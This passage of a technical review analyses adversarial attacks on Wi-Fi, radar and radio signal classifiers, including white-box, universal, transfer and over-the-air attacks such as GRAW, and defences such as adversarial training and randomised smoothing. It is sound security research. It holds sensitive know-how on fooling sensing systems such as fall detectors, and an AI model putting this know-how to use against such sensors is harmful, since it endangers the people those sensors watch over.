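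An attacker without access to the model succeeds much less often. At 5 dB, perturbations computed on a surrogate model succeed between a fifth and a third as often as white-box ones. A universal perturbation succeeds more often than those computed on a surrogate, with only a third of their energy.

The universal attack requires access to the model but not to the recording being attacked, because the attacker builds the perturbation in advance from other recordings. On CSI-Bench at 10 dB it succeeds 46.4% of the time, compared with 59% for the white-box attack, which computes a new perturbation for each recording. Not knowing the recording lowers the attacker's success rate much less than not knowing the model. This is bad for the defender, because an attacker who has to act while someone is moving can't know the full recording in advance.

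### Spread between runs

Success rates varied widely between runs. In the earlier version, white-box attacks at 10 dB had an average success rate of 62.3% on UT-HAR, a University of Toronto dataset with seven activities, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for this average is about 48 points, so in most runs the attacks must have either almost always failed or almost always succeeded.

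Much of the spread probably comes from combining two kinds of attack. Runs in which the perturbation had to resemble a natural change in the channel hardly ever succeeded. If a third of the runs failed completely and the rest had a success rate of 93%, the average would be 62%, which describes neither kind of attack, and the standard deviation would be 44 points.

### Differences between architectures

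The earlier version compared three small models, which compressed each recording before classifying it, with three larger ones that processed the full recording. All six were accurate without an attack, although they ranged from 28,800 to 11.2 million parameters.

White-box attacks succeeded more often on the small models than on the larger ones, with success rates of 42.9% versus 35.9% on UT-HAR and 41.7% versus 26.9% on the NTU-Fi activities. In the current version, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use a different set of models and now conclude that simple architectures resist attacks better than large sequence and vision models do.

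The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a small model isn't necessarily simple. The small models in the earlier version used a separately trained encoder to compress the recordings, and this encoder may have been their weak point. But the change shows that parameter count is a poor guide to robustness.

The encoder also affected the transfer results. Non-targeted perturbations computed on one small model at 10 dB fooled another small model 83.2% of the time, compared with 16.2% between the larger models. The small models all started from the same encoder, so an attacker using one as a surrogate for another already had a close match to a large part of the target. Transfer between small and larger models succeeded at most 16% of the time, which better indicates what an attacker could do without a surrogate that started from the target's encoder.

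The current version includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. On the NTU-Fi activities, universal perturbations at 10 dB succeeded against it 34.3% of the time, although it seems very robust when judged by white-box attacks, which succeeded only 4.2% of the time on average.

A white-box attacker can always use the universal perturbation, so the best white-box attack with the same budget and constraints must succeed at least as often. Even if all the successes behind the 4.2% average came from one of the four budgets, the rate at that budget would be below 17%, half the universal rate. The white-box search must therefore have missed many errors that the budget and constraints allowed.

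One possible cause is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks when a model is very confident. An attack with a margin loss would test this. Some of the apparent advantage of simple architectures may come from the attack failing to find perturbations that would fool them.

### The physical constraints

A digital attack can change the CSI in ways that would be unusual in a real room. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore repeat their attacks with constraints that make the perturbation vary more like a Wi-Fi channel. In the earlier version, a sequence of operations applied these constraints after every update of the perturbation.

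The first operation makes the perturbation similar on neighbouring frequencies. Reflections arrive at slightly different times, and the spread of these delays, τ, determines how quickly the channel can change from one frequency to the next. One version of the operation replaces the perturbation on each subcarrier with a weighted sum over all subcarriers, with weights

C_ij = exp(−(2πτ|f_i − f_j|)²),

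where f_i and f_j are the frequencies of two subcarriers. With a delay spread of 50 nanoseconds and the usual Wi-Fi spacing of 312.5 kHz, the weight is 0.99 for immediate neighbours, 0.38 for subcarriers ten places apart and 0.02 for those twenty places apart. A perturbation that jumps up and down between neighbours mostly cancels out.

The next operation smooths the perturbation over time by averaging each value with those just before and after it, using bell-curve weights. People move slowly compared with the Wi-Fi packet rate, so the CSI should not change abruptly from one packet to the next.

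A third operation accounts for the correlation between signals at antennas on the same device, which arises because the antennas receive overlapping sets of reflections. The software estimates the covariance matrix R from clean CSI, factors it as R = LLᴴ, and multiplies the perturbation by L. (Lᴴ is L transposed, with the sign of every imaginary part reversed.) If the perturbation's values were independent with equal variance before this step, they would have covariance R after it.

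Finally, the software rescales the perturbation to the full budget, which limits the total energy and makes up for any energy lost in the smoothing.

The smoothing weakens the attack by removing directions that were useful to the attacker. Suppose it replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. This removes a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 but leaves a constant pattern unchanged. If 90% of the gradient's energy is in the alternating pattern and 10% is in the constant one, only the constant part remains. After rescaling to its original power, the smoothed perturbation raises the linearised loss only 32% as much as the perturbation did before smoothing, so the attacker would need 10 dB more power for the same effect.

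In the current version, the constraints reduce the average success rate from 53.5% to 27.1% on the NTU-Fi activities and from 75.4% to 19.3% on those in CSI-Bench. They also considerably increase the computation the attack requires. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that testing with unconstrained attacks substantially overstates the danger from a transmitter.

These averages don't show how much the remaining danger depends on power. On CSI-Bench, the unconstrained average of 75.4% is higher than the 69.4% reported for the strongest budget, 5 dB, so the figures for each budget must also include constrained attacks. If each figure gives equal weight to both kinds, the constrained attacks at 5 dB must have succeeded at least 38.8% of the time, since the unconstrained ones can't have exceeded 100%. The same calculation gives at least 29.6% for NTU-Fi. Strong perturbations can therefore still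 cause many misclassifications under the constraints.

The earlier version made the constraints look far more effective. Its constrained white-box attack succeeded on average 0.2% of the time on each of the two activity datasets and 1.0% on identification, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes concluded that the constraints almost entirely neutralised the attacks. But universal perturbations that preserved the same correlations succeeded 22.4% of the time at 10 dB. As with the MLP, a white-box attacker could have used those perturbations, so the white-box search probably missed perturbations that would have caused errors.

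The search also penalized perturbed recordings that differed statistically from clean ones, which may explain part of the failure. Repeated smoothing is another possible cause. A true projection doesn't change a perturbation that already satisfies the constraints, but this procedure smooths it again. After 100 rounds, the software has smoothed the first step's contribution 100 times, which is equivalent to smoothing it once with a bell curve ten times as wide. The result is much smoother than the physical argument requires.

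Averaging the universal perturbation's updates over batches of recordings also made the perturbation less effective. Averaging without the correlation constraint lowered the success rate from 48.3% to 31.7%, and using both lowered it to 0.8%.

The constrained attacks also serve as a rough control for noise. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes observe that unconstrained perturbations concentrate on particular groups of subcarriers, while constrained ones look more like random noise. At 10 dB, the constrained white-box attacks in the earlier version succeeded at most 5% of the time, so adding a perturbation with 10% of the signal's energy isn't enough by itself to make these models fail. The unconstrained attacks worked mainly because of the perturbation's structure. Shahriar and colleagues similarly observe that scrambling the entries of an adversarial perturbation changes the model's internal response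 to it, while scrambling ordinary noise changes the response very little.

However, the constraints describe how a channel changes naturally, not what a transmitter can do. The router in the study by Kim and colleagues alters the known symbols on each subcarrier separately, so the CSI can change sharply from one frequency to the next. It can also change the symbols from packet to packet. But a single transmit antenna has less freedom than the benchmark allows in one respect, because altering its symbols changes the channel estimates at all the receive antennas by the same percentage. The constrained success rate is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit for every real attacker.

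### Does vulnerability depend on the task?

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that activity recognition is highly susceptible to attack, while identification has a "stark inherent resistance". But the current version of their paper uses non-targeted attacks for activity recognition and targeted ones for identification, so the figures differ in attack goal as well as task.

The researchers reduce this problem by trying up to five wrong identities for each recording. How much this helps depends on the number of people in the dataset.

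The sweep covers every wrong identity among the five people in CSI-Bench, so it is effectively non-targeted if reaching any wrong identity counts as a success. At 10 dB it succeeds about 1% of the time, compared with 59% for activity recognition.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes say that they aggregate the successes, which could also mean that they average over all the attempts. Suppose the attacker makes four attempts on each of 100 recordings, and four of the 400 attempts succeed, for an average of 1%. An attacker who accepts any wrong identity then succeeds on four recordings if each success is on a different recording, but on only one if all four are on the same recording. The non-targeted success rate is therefore between 1% and 4%, far below 59%. So under either meaning, the attacker's goal does not explain the gap on CSI-Bench.

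The search could still have missed errors. A fading gradient is a less likely explanation here than it was for the MLP, because a targeted attack on cross-entropy keeps a strong gradient when the model is confident in the true label. That gradient is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_y, the direction that raises the target's score fastest relative to the true label's score. The gradients of these scores could still fade inside the network.

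The CSI-Bench identification models seem hard to fool with these attacks, but this may be specific to that dataset. The two tasks use different recordings and labels, and a model that tells five people apart could be relying on some detail of how the researchers collected the data.

The sweep is less complete for NTU-Fi, where the identification task has 14 people. Five targets leave eight of the 13 wrong identities untried, so a recording counts as a failure if the attacker could push it only towards one of those eight. This may miss few successes if the five targets are the wrong identities that the model ranks as most likely, since errors on ImageNet usually fell on such labels. If the benchmark averages over attempts instead of counting a recording as a success when any attempt on it succeeds, the non-targeted success rate could be up to five times the reported one, even without the other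 eight identities.

The earlier version is a more direct test because it used both kinds of attack on both tasks. These are its average white-box success rates over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 dB.

| Dataset | Labels | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | 7 activities | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| NTU-Fi activities | 6 activities | 61.3% | 47.6% |
| NTU-Fi identification | 14 people | 57.4% | 33.8% |

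On NTU-Fi, the success rate for identification is 4 points lower than for activity recognition when both attacks are non-targeted, and 14 points lower when both are targeted. The current version compares non-targeted attacks on activity recognition with targeted attacks on identification. This gives a difference of 27 points, most of which comes from switching from non-targeted to targeted attacks.

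The non-targeted averages combine projected gradient descent with DeepFool, while the targeted averages use only projected gradient descent, so part of the difference between the columns could come from the method. This doesn't affect the 4-point difference between the tasks, since both were tested with the same non-targeted methods, but that difference means little when the spreads are about 40 points.

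The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that identification is safer than activity recognition. On NTU-Fi, identification models were almost as vulnerable as activity models when any misclassification counted as a success. The models trained on CSI-Bench recordings may be much harder to fool, but a non-targeted attack with several loss functions would test this more convincingly than the sweep did.

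In the earlier version, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also found large differences between individual labels. They measured how easily an attacker can "conceal" an activity, by getting it classified as something else, and "promote" one, by getting other activities classified as it. The patterns were very different on NTU-Fi and UT-HAR, even with the same ResNet-18 network. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attribute this to the data, so a model's average success rate may be a poor guide to how safe it is to use for detecting falls.

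### Wi-Fi gestures

A study of gesture recognition provides an independent check on the high white-box success rates. In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked models trained on two public datasets, Widar and SignFi, the latter containing sign language gestures. As in the benchmark, they solved the power-limited problem and added the perturbation directly to the model's input.

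The non-targeted attacks used the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool, while the targeted attacks used only the first two. The success rate reached 97% for non-targeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. Non-targeted attacks also had a higher success rate in the earlier version of the benchmark. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because these are the best results for each goal, and only the non-targeted attacks included DeepFool.

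The 97% is also consistent with the benchmark's much lower averages, because Yin and colleagues report a maximum, while Gopalakrishnan and Hailes average over several models and include constrained attacks. A benchmark with an average success rate of 65% could easily include individual models on which attacks succeed 97% of the time.

The two studies seem to differ more on how much power an attack needs. Yin and colleagues illustrate their attack at a PSR of 10⁻⁴ (−40 dB), at which the perturbed waveform almost overlaps the clean one, and say that perturbations this small can mislead the model. In the benchmark, white-box attacks at 40 dB succeeded only 3.0% of the time on NTU-Fi. Normalisation could explain part of this difference. The illustrated signal's amplitude ranges from about 0.4 to 1, so much of its energy is in a constant part that the benchmark's normalisation would remove. A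 perturbation at −40 dB relative to such a signal might be closer to −20 dB after normalisation.

Yin and colleagues attacked gesture-recognition models by combining universal perturbations with surrogate models, and achieved a success rate of up to 95.6% across different environments and models. The attacker knew which gestures the target model recognised, but not its parameters, training data or live inputs.

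They then tested an attacker who could eavesdrop on the sensing signals but did not know the gestures or have labels for the signals. The attacker used k-means clustering to divide the recordings into groups of similar ones, then trained a surrogate to predict each recording's group. Perturbations computed on this surrogate had an average success rate of 80%.

This works because the attack is non-targeted. If one group consists mostly of "push" gestures, the attacker only needs to make a recording look as if it doesn't belong to that group, and doesn't need to know that the gesture is a push. An attacker who wanted the model to output "push" would have to find out which group corresponds to that gesture.

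The 80% average is far higher than the benchmark's transfer rates of 14.5% and 22.1%, even though the benchmark's perturbations had about a third of the signal's energy. In the earlier version of the benchmark, transfer rates ranged from 83.2% between models with a shared encoder to less than 10% from small models to larger ones. Transfer therefore depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, which may explain the difference. Universal perturbations may also have raised Yin and colleagues' average, because a perturbation that works on many recordings might depend less on the details of one model.

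### Radar gestures

Radar sensing uses different inputs but has similar weaknesses. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) attacked models that recognise six hand gestures, such as swiping left and drumming, from low-power radar data. Each input is a sequence of 50 images that show the strength of reflections by distance and speed. The dataset has 2,347 recordings of nine people.

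The study tested only targeted attacks, which it describes as the most restrictive case. Because a successful targeted attack also causes a misclassification, the results can still show that radar models are vulnerable to non-targeted attacks, but not how much easier those attacks would be.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested black-box attacks more carefully than the Wi-Fi benchmark, where the surrogate and target models learn from the same dataset. They trained models on two sets of recordings with no people in common and used three architectures: a small convolutional network with 647,000 parameters, a larger one with 8.1 million, and a convolutional network followed by a recurrent layer that tracks changes over time. In one scenario, the attacker knew the architecture but had recordings of other people. In another, the attacker had the training data but did not know the architecture, and in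 the hardest, the attacker had neither.

The models were vulnerable to both white-box and black-box attacks. As in the Wi-Fi studies, an attacker didn't need the target model itself, but the success rates can't be compared directly because the goals and attack methods differ. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the perturbations concentrated on parts of the input that mattered to the model's decision, much as the unconstrained Wi-Fi perturbations concentrated on certain subcarriers.

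In their most unusual attack, Ozbulak and colleagues could change the model's prediction by perturbing only the padding frames, without altering the gesture itself. They had padded recordings shorter than 50 frames, roughly the average length, with a median frame computed from the whole dataset. Swiping left takes 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.16 seconds for all gestures, so a typical left swipe fills about 37 frames and leaves 13 for padding.

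Software adds the padding to the data from the antenna, so an attacker with a transmitter could not alter the padding, but someone with access to the data just before classification could.

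## Over-the-air experiments with radio hardware

An attacker who transmits a perturbation has to choose it before knowing the exact signal it will disturb. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, give this as the reason image attacks don't carry over directly to radio. In activity recognition, the attacker also has to disturb the first packets before most of the movement has happened, whereas the model may classify the movement only after two seconds of it.

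A router also can't raise the channel estimate at one of the device's antennas and lower it at another, because altering a known symbol changes the estimates at all the antennas by the same percentage. The device uses the same estimates to decode the packet's data, so a perturbation that misleads the sensing model can also corrupt the data. A slow connection may then reveal the attack.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes consider the worst transmitted attack mathematically intractable because the receiver's synchronisation and automatic gain control, which adjusts amplification to the incoming signal's strength, are not differentiable. Hardware experiments therefore show only the effects of the particular attacks tested, and stronger ones may exist.

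### How GRAW chooses a perturbation

Kim and colleagues built GRAW to disrupt activity recognition from a router. It starts with a surrogate classifier trained on earlier recordings of the same activities. The surrogate is a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards. For each recording, GRAW uses the fast gradient method to compute a non-targeted reference perturbation against the surrogate.

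The router can't use this method live because the gradient depends on the whole recording. GRAW instead trains a second network to imitate the reference perturbations using the five most recent channel estimates, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 estimates per second.

The training method is generative adversarial imitation learning. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the reference perturbations from the imitations, given the channel estimates for each. The imitating network learns to fool it. Training happens in advance, and only the imitating network runs during the attack.

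The router estimates the channel from packets that the device sends, since the path affects signals the same way in both directions. Movement soon makes this estimate outdated. Kim and colleagues calculate that it stays accurate for about 20 milliseconds with 5 GHz Wi-Fi and a person moving at 1.5 metres per second, so GRAW updates the perturbation at that interval.

The imitating network proposes a separate change for each receiving antenna, which the router usually can't produce. For one transmitting antenna and one subcarrier, let h be the list of channels to the receiving antennas, a the list of proposed changes, and x the known symbol. GRAW adds

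b = x (h·a) / ‖h‖²

to the symbol, which brings the channel estimates as close as possible to the proposed ones.

Suppose x is 1, the channels are (1, 2) and the proposed change is (0.3, 0.1). The formula gives b = 0.1, and the estimates change by (0.1, 0.2). If the proposed change points along the gradient, the actual change raises the linearised loss half as much as the proposed change would. If the channels were (1, 1) and the proposed change were (0.1, −0.1), b would be zero and the router could do nothing.

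In practice, this restriction made little difference. On recorded data, Kim and colleagues compared GRAW with a hypothetical router that could send each antenna its own training signal. The two differed in PSR by less than 1.9 dB when the attack halved accuracy, and by less than 0.1 dB when it reduced accuracy to chance.

### Results on recorded data

Most of GRAW's results come from adding perturbations to recordings. Kim and colleagues used two public datasets, TAR and JAR, and collected a third, RUAR, with 1,440 samples.

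| Dataset | Band | Antennas, router and device | Activities | People | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 5 GHz | 1 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| JAR | 2.4 GHz | 1 and 3 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| RUAR | 2.4 GHz | 2 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The experiments tested attacks on seven kinds of model. One had the same architecture as the surrogate. The others included convolutional networks, a transformer and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. Some models took channel estimates as input, and others took statistics or frequency maps computed from those estimates.

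Success is again the relative loss of accuracy, so for an accurate model a fall to chance counts as a loss of about 80%.

GRAW was the only transmitted attack in the comparison that could reduce every model to chance-level performance. On TAR, it needed a PSR 2 dB lower than the next best transmitted attack to cause a 50% loss, and 11 dB lower to cause an 80% loss. It needed at most 1.9 dB more than the digital attacks to cause the same losses, although those attacks could edit the model's input directly.

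GRAW also worked when the environment changed. It reached a 75% loss at −3 dB when the path between router and device was obstructed in the surrogate's recordings but clear in the target's. Behavioural cloning, which learns from the same reference perturbations by ordinary supervised training, needed +3 dB for the same loss.

Kim and colleagues did not test random noise of equal power. This matters because GRAW's perturbations are strong, and random changes to each packet might also hide much of a person's movement. Behavioural cloning needed more power, which shows that the design of the perturbation matters, but it doesn't show how much of the damage random noise would cause.

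### The live test

For the live test, Kim and colleagues ran GRAW on software-defined radios, which process signals with a program that can be changed. They used the same equipment and room as for RUAR. Computing each perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

At a PSR of −4 dB, the model lost more than half of its accuracy, while 99.7% of the 1,000-byte packets arrived intact. Raising the PSR to −3 dB reduced that share to 96.3%.

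At a PSR of −4 dB, the perturbation has 63% of the training signal's amplitude, using the usual conversion for amplitude ratios. If the perturbation is equally strong throughout, it has 40% of the training signal's energy. The payload is unaltered, so these percentages don't apply to the whole packet.

Halving accuracy also leaves usable information in the signal. A model that started at 93% accuracy, the surrogates' average, would still be right up to 46% of the time, while guessing among five activities would be right 20% of the time. GRAW reached chance at about −2 dB. The packet results above are for antennas that carry separate streams of data. When the antennas instead reinforce one stream, Kim and colleagues report reliable communication up to a PSR of +2 dB.

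The bit error rates were 0.03% at −4 dB and 0.06% at −3 dB. The errors were concentrated in a few packets with badly distorted channel estimates, and some of those packets had nearly half of their bits wrong. If the errors had been independent, only about 9% of packets at −4 dB and 0.8% at −3 dB would have arrived intact.

The live attack followed the same trend as the attack on recordings and did slightly better at low power. Kim and colleagues attribute the small differences to radio equipment effects such as frequency errors. The live test covers GRAW in one room. The comparisons with other attacks, the tests across environments and the near-zero accuracy on falls all come from recorded data.

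### An attack through unnoticeable packet changes

Li, Xu and colleagues had also altered the known symbols in Wi-Fi packets two years earlier, in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (2024). They used one fixed perturbation for all activities instead of adapting it as the person moved. Their transmitter and receiver were software-defined radios two metres apart, and 35 volunteers performed six activities across an apartment, an office and a balcony.

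Their live tests were targeted and white-box. The activity model gave the attacker's chosen wrong label in 90.47% of cases, and a model that identifies people did so in 83.83%. In digital tests, non-targeted attacks succeeded in 89.83% of cases against the activity model and 86.33% against the identification model.

The live results still give a lower bound on the success of non-targeted attacks. Without an attack, the activity model gave the chosen label only 0.58% of the time, so the measure must exclude recordings of the chosen activity itself. Every targeted success is therefore also a misclassification, and an attacker who accepted any wrong label would have succeeded on at least 90.47% of the included recordings.

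In the digital tests, targeted attacks on activity recognition succeeded nearly 100% of the time, more often than non-targeted ones. The two success rates cover different recordings, so this does not contradict the rule that any wrong label is at least as easy to reach as a particular one. A fixed perturbation that makes the model output "sit" every time leaves the sitting recordings correctly labelled. With six equally common activities, it causes errors on at most 83% of all recordings. The non-targeted perturbation caused more errors overall, leaving only 6.4% of recordings correctly labelled.

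The attack had little effect on communication. Average packet loss rose from 14.24% to 16.23%, although the link was already poor without the attack.

Li and colleagues define PSR as the ratio of the perturbation's length to the signal's length and cap it at 0.05. This is −26 dB, or 0.25% of the signal's energy, which makes the attack look far weaker than GRAW. But the perturbation they transmitted may have been stronger. Their algorithm can also multiply each symbol by anything from 0.5 to 3, and tripling just one of 52 equally strong subcarriers would give a PSR more than five times the cap. If the cap applies to each update rather than to the total perturbation, the updates could add up to much more than 5%.

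Kim and colleagues tested an adapted version of this attack, and on TAR it needed at least 2 dB more power than GRAW to halve accuracy. The results may differ partly because Li and colleagues knew the target model in their main tests. When they designed the perturbation on a different model, the targeted success rate fell from 98% to 66% for a target trained on data from other people, and to 20% for a transformer. Many of the failed targeted attacks may still have caused misclassifications, so non-targeted success could have fallen less.

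### Attacks from a separate transmitter

A separate attacker doesn't need to control the router, but its signal has to arrive during the part of the packet that the device measures. Li and colleagues object that earlier attacks of this kind also disturb the payload, causing packet losses or decoding errors that users may notice.

In *WiAdv*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a system to attack Wi-Fi gesture recognition. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, describe it as a targeted attack that makes one gesture model, Widar3, output a chosen label.

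Cao and colleagues' own attack, WiIntruder, is non-targeted. It maximises the difference between the model's output and the true state while capping the perturbation's largest entry instead of its total power. A single-antenna transmitter adds its signal to the legitimate one, so the device measures the true channel plus the perturbation as received across the room.

WiIntruder uses one perturbation against several kinds of sensing. The search for this perturbation accounts for timing errors and distortion along the signal's path, and a generative network then produces variants of it to make the attack harder to detect. The attacker designs the perturbation on models it knows, does not know the models it attacks, and does not coordinate with the legitimate devices.

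Cao and colleagues report accuracy reductions of 79.6% for activity recognition, 65.2% for respiratory monitoring, 68.3% for user authentication and 78.4% for indoor localisation. The cap on individual entries doesn't determine the perturbation's power, so these reductions can't be compared directly with GRAW's results.

### Modulation and device recognition

Hardware tests on modulation classifiers give clearer evidence that the perturbation's design matters. Sandler and colleagues sent signals with fixed, precomputed perturbations between two software-defined radios, and compared the perturbations with Gaussian noise and shuffled versions of the same perturbations, both at equal power. The classifier normally labelled the dataset with over 99% accuracy. The perturbations caused many errors, but neither control reduced accuracy substantially.

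They also sent signals from a public dataset of 24 modulation types over distances from 4 to 16 feet, including one test without a direct line of sight. The received signal weakened by 11.8 dB over this range, but accuracy changed by less than 1%, with or without the attack. The signal and perturbation came from the same transmitter, so extra distance weakened both and didn't change the ratio between them.

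Going from simulation to a 4-foot radio link lowered accuracy by 5.4% without the attack and 3.7% with it. The accuracy lost to the attack therefore shrank by only 1.7 percentage points.

Sandler and colleagues then transmitted the perturbation from a second radio with random delays, and the attack became only moderately less effective. This hardware test comes closest to simulating an independent attacker who doesn't know when a signal will start. However, the radios shared a clock through a cable, which removed the frequency errors that two independent devices would have.

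Adding random phase shifts while designing the perturbation was crucial to making the attack work over the air. Noise remains a problem for fixed perturbations. In simulation, adding enough noise after the perturbation removed its effect entirely. The over-the-air experiments used short radio links and did not test this thoroughly.

The perturbations had little effect on the message. At 14 dB below the signal, they raised the average bit error rate by less than one percentage point compared with Gaussian noise of equal power.

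In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022) attacked a model that identifies devices by small imperfections in their transmitters. The model was 59% accurate on five legitimate devices. Other radios passed for those devices only 30% of the time when replaying recordings of them, compared with 20% when sending their own signals.

Restuccia and colleagues attribute this poor result to the radio channel. The replaying radios also added imperfections, which may have contributed because the model classifies signals by such imperfections. An attack that used the model's outputs to learn how to filter its transmissions for the model and the channel was much more effective than accurate replay, causing misclassification up to 97% of the time.

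### Does a transmitted attack need more power?

When the attacker controls the legitimate transmitter, sending the attack over the air seems to require little extra power. GRAW needed at most 1.9 dB more power than digital attacks on recordings, and its live results followed the same pattern as the recorded ones. Sandler and colleagues also found little difference between results in simulation and over a radio link.

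Li and colleagues saw a larger loss. The success rate of their targeted attacks fell from nearly 100% in software to 90.47% over the air for activity recognition, and from 98.63% to 83.83% for identifying people. They did not measure how much extra power would make up the difference.

These results are weaker evidence about a separate attacker, whose signal takes a different path. In simulations of fading, ignoring this path could make an attack much weaker. The test with a second radio suggests a smaller effect, but only at short range and with a shared clock.

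Comparing power across studies is much harder, as the live results show.

| Study | Live attack | Stated perturbation level | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Non-targeted, activities | −4 dB, from average amplitudes | More than 50% relative accuracy loss |
| Li and colleagues | Targeted, activities | Length ratio capped at 0.05 (−26 dB) | 90.47% given the chosen label |
| Sandler and colleagues | Non-targeted, modulation | −14 dB in the decoding test | Much larger accuracy loss than with equal-power noise |

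The results of GRAW and Li and colleagues are hard to compare directly. On the reported figures, GRAW used 22 dB more power and did less damage, but Li and colleagues knew the target model, and their power cap may not cover the full perturbation. The two studies also measure success differently. For non-targeted attacks, Li and colleagues subtract accuracy under attack from clean accuracy, while GRAW also divides the difference by clean accuracy. Li and colleagues' digital result of 89.83% would be 93% by GRAW's definition.

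GRAW also looks surprisingly strong next to the software benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes. Its live attack removed more than half of the accuracy with about 40% of the signal's energy, while the benchmark's perturbations, computed on a surrogate, succeeded 22.1% of the time on home recordings with 32%. This comparison doesn't show that attacks work better over the air, because the benchmark uses different models, recordings and surrogates, and may measure energy after normalisation.

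A fair comparison of software and over-the-air attacks would use the same model, people and perturbation in both, and measure the power each needs to cause the same accuracy loss. It would also test random noise at each power level.

### Using the attack to protect privacy

Kim and colleagues intend GRAW as a privacy defence that users switch on when they need it. Switching it on automatically would require the router to detect unauthorised recognition, which isn't currently feasible because the recognition runs entirely inside the other device.

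The GRAW paper recommends limiting how long the system is active because strong perturbations noticeably degrade the Wi-Fi link. The router would also need to disrupt unwanted observers without disabling legitimate sensing, such as a fall alarm. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

GRAW's design also leaves gaps in its protection. The router alters only its own packets, so an observer could measure packets from another transmitter instead. The router estimates its channel to an observer from packets the observer sends, so it cannot do this for an observer that only listens. The perturbation might still disrupt that observer's model, but GRAW could not adapt it to that channel.

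Other researchers have proposed similar defences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing*, also change the known symbols to control what a sensing device measures. Shankar and Chakraborty (2025), in *Practical Defense Against Adversarial WiFi Sensing*, perturbed recorded channel estimates and reduced an observer's accuracy from 98% to 17% when choosing among 100 indoor positions.

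An accuracy of 17% is far above the 1% expected from guessing, but the median location error was about 7 metres in an area of 13.5 by 11 metres, which is about what random guessing would give. Shankar and Chakraborty's objective targets a specific wrong position, although any wrong position would protect the user. They did not transmit the perturbation, so its effect on a real link is untested.

### Deployed sensing products

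These experiments tested attacks on research models, so they don't show whether a commercial fall detector or motion sensor would fail in the same way. A commercial product may process the signal differently or combine Wi-Fi with another sensor, which could make an attack harder. It could also be easier to fool than the research models.

GRAW is hard to deploy on ordinary routers. Kim and colleagues say that commodity Wi-Fi chipsets and open-source router firmware such as OpenWRT or DD-WRT don't give software access to the training signal. They want manufacturers to build GRAW into their products.

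Li and colleagues assume instead that an attacker could alter the signal through malicious firmware, and name the same two platforms as a possible means of doing so. They used software-defined radios in their experiments, so they did not demonstrate this on a commercial router. The barrier also doesn't stop an attacker who uses a separate radio.

A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that these attacks don't happen. If an attack makes a sensor label a fall as walking, its owner will probably assume the sensor made an ordinary mistake. Telling the two apart would require a record of the channel estimates, and even then the perturbation might look like natural interference.

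## Tests on models trained or certified to resist the attack

Most of the attacks described so far were aimed at models that had not been trained to resist them. A defence would ideally be judged by the model's true robust accuracy at a power budget P, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers usually cannot compute this number for a neural network, but one kind of test gives an upper bound on it and another gives a lower bound.

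An attack gives an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. If the model misclassifies 700 of 1,000 recordings under attack, that accuracy is at most 30%. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's label for a particular input, so certificates give a lower bound. If they cover 200 recordings that the model classifies correctly, robust accuracy is at least 20%. The remaining 100 recordings are undecided.

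True robust accuracy cannot rise as the power budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. An upper bound found by attacking the model therefore also holds at larger budgets. A certified lower bound also holds at smaller budgets, but it does not guarantee accuracy at larger ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters θ to make the average worst-case loss small, instead of the average loss on clean inputs:

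minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖² ≤ P ].

The inner maximisation is the non-targeted attack. For each batch of training data, the software attacks the current model, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. The attacks make training slow. In the earlier version of their Wi-Fi benchmark, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used 20 attack steps and five restarts, which adds about 100 gradient computations to each model update.

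Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues object that the receiver has to know what kind of attack the adversary will use. In the formula, the receiver needs to know only the power budget, because the maximum is taken over every perturbation within that budget. In practice, a particular search method approximates the maximum, so their objection has some merit. If the search is weak, training can reduce the loss by making the search fail, for example by flattening the gradient around the training inputs, without removing the perturbations that cause errors.

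Robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) train several classifiers, each on perturbations of a different strength. A separate network estimates whether a new signal is perturbed and how strongly, and the system uses the matching classifier. They report accuracy 30–50% higher than with conventional adversarial training. However, an attacker can also target the estimator, because a perturbation that causes a wrong estimate sends the signal to the wrong classifier.

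### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. It makes each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change the winner. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winner cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

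R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

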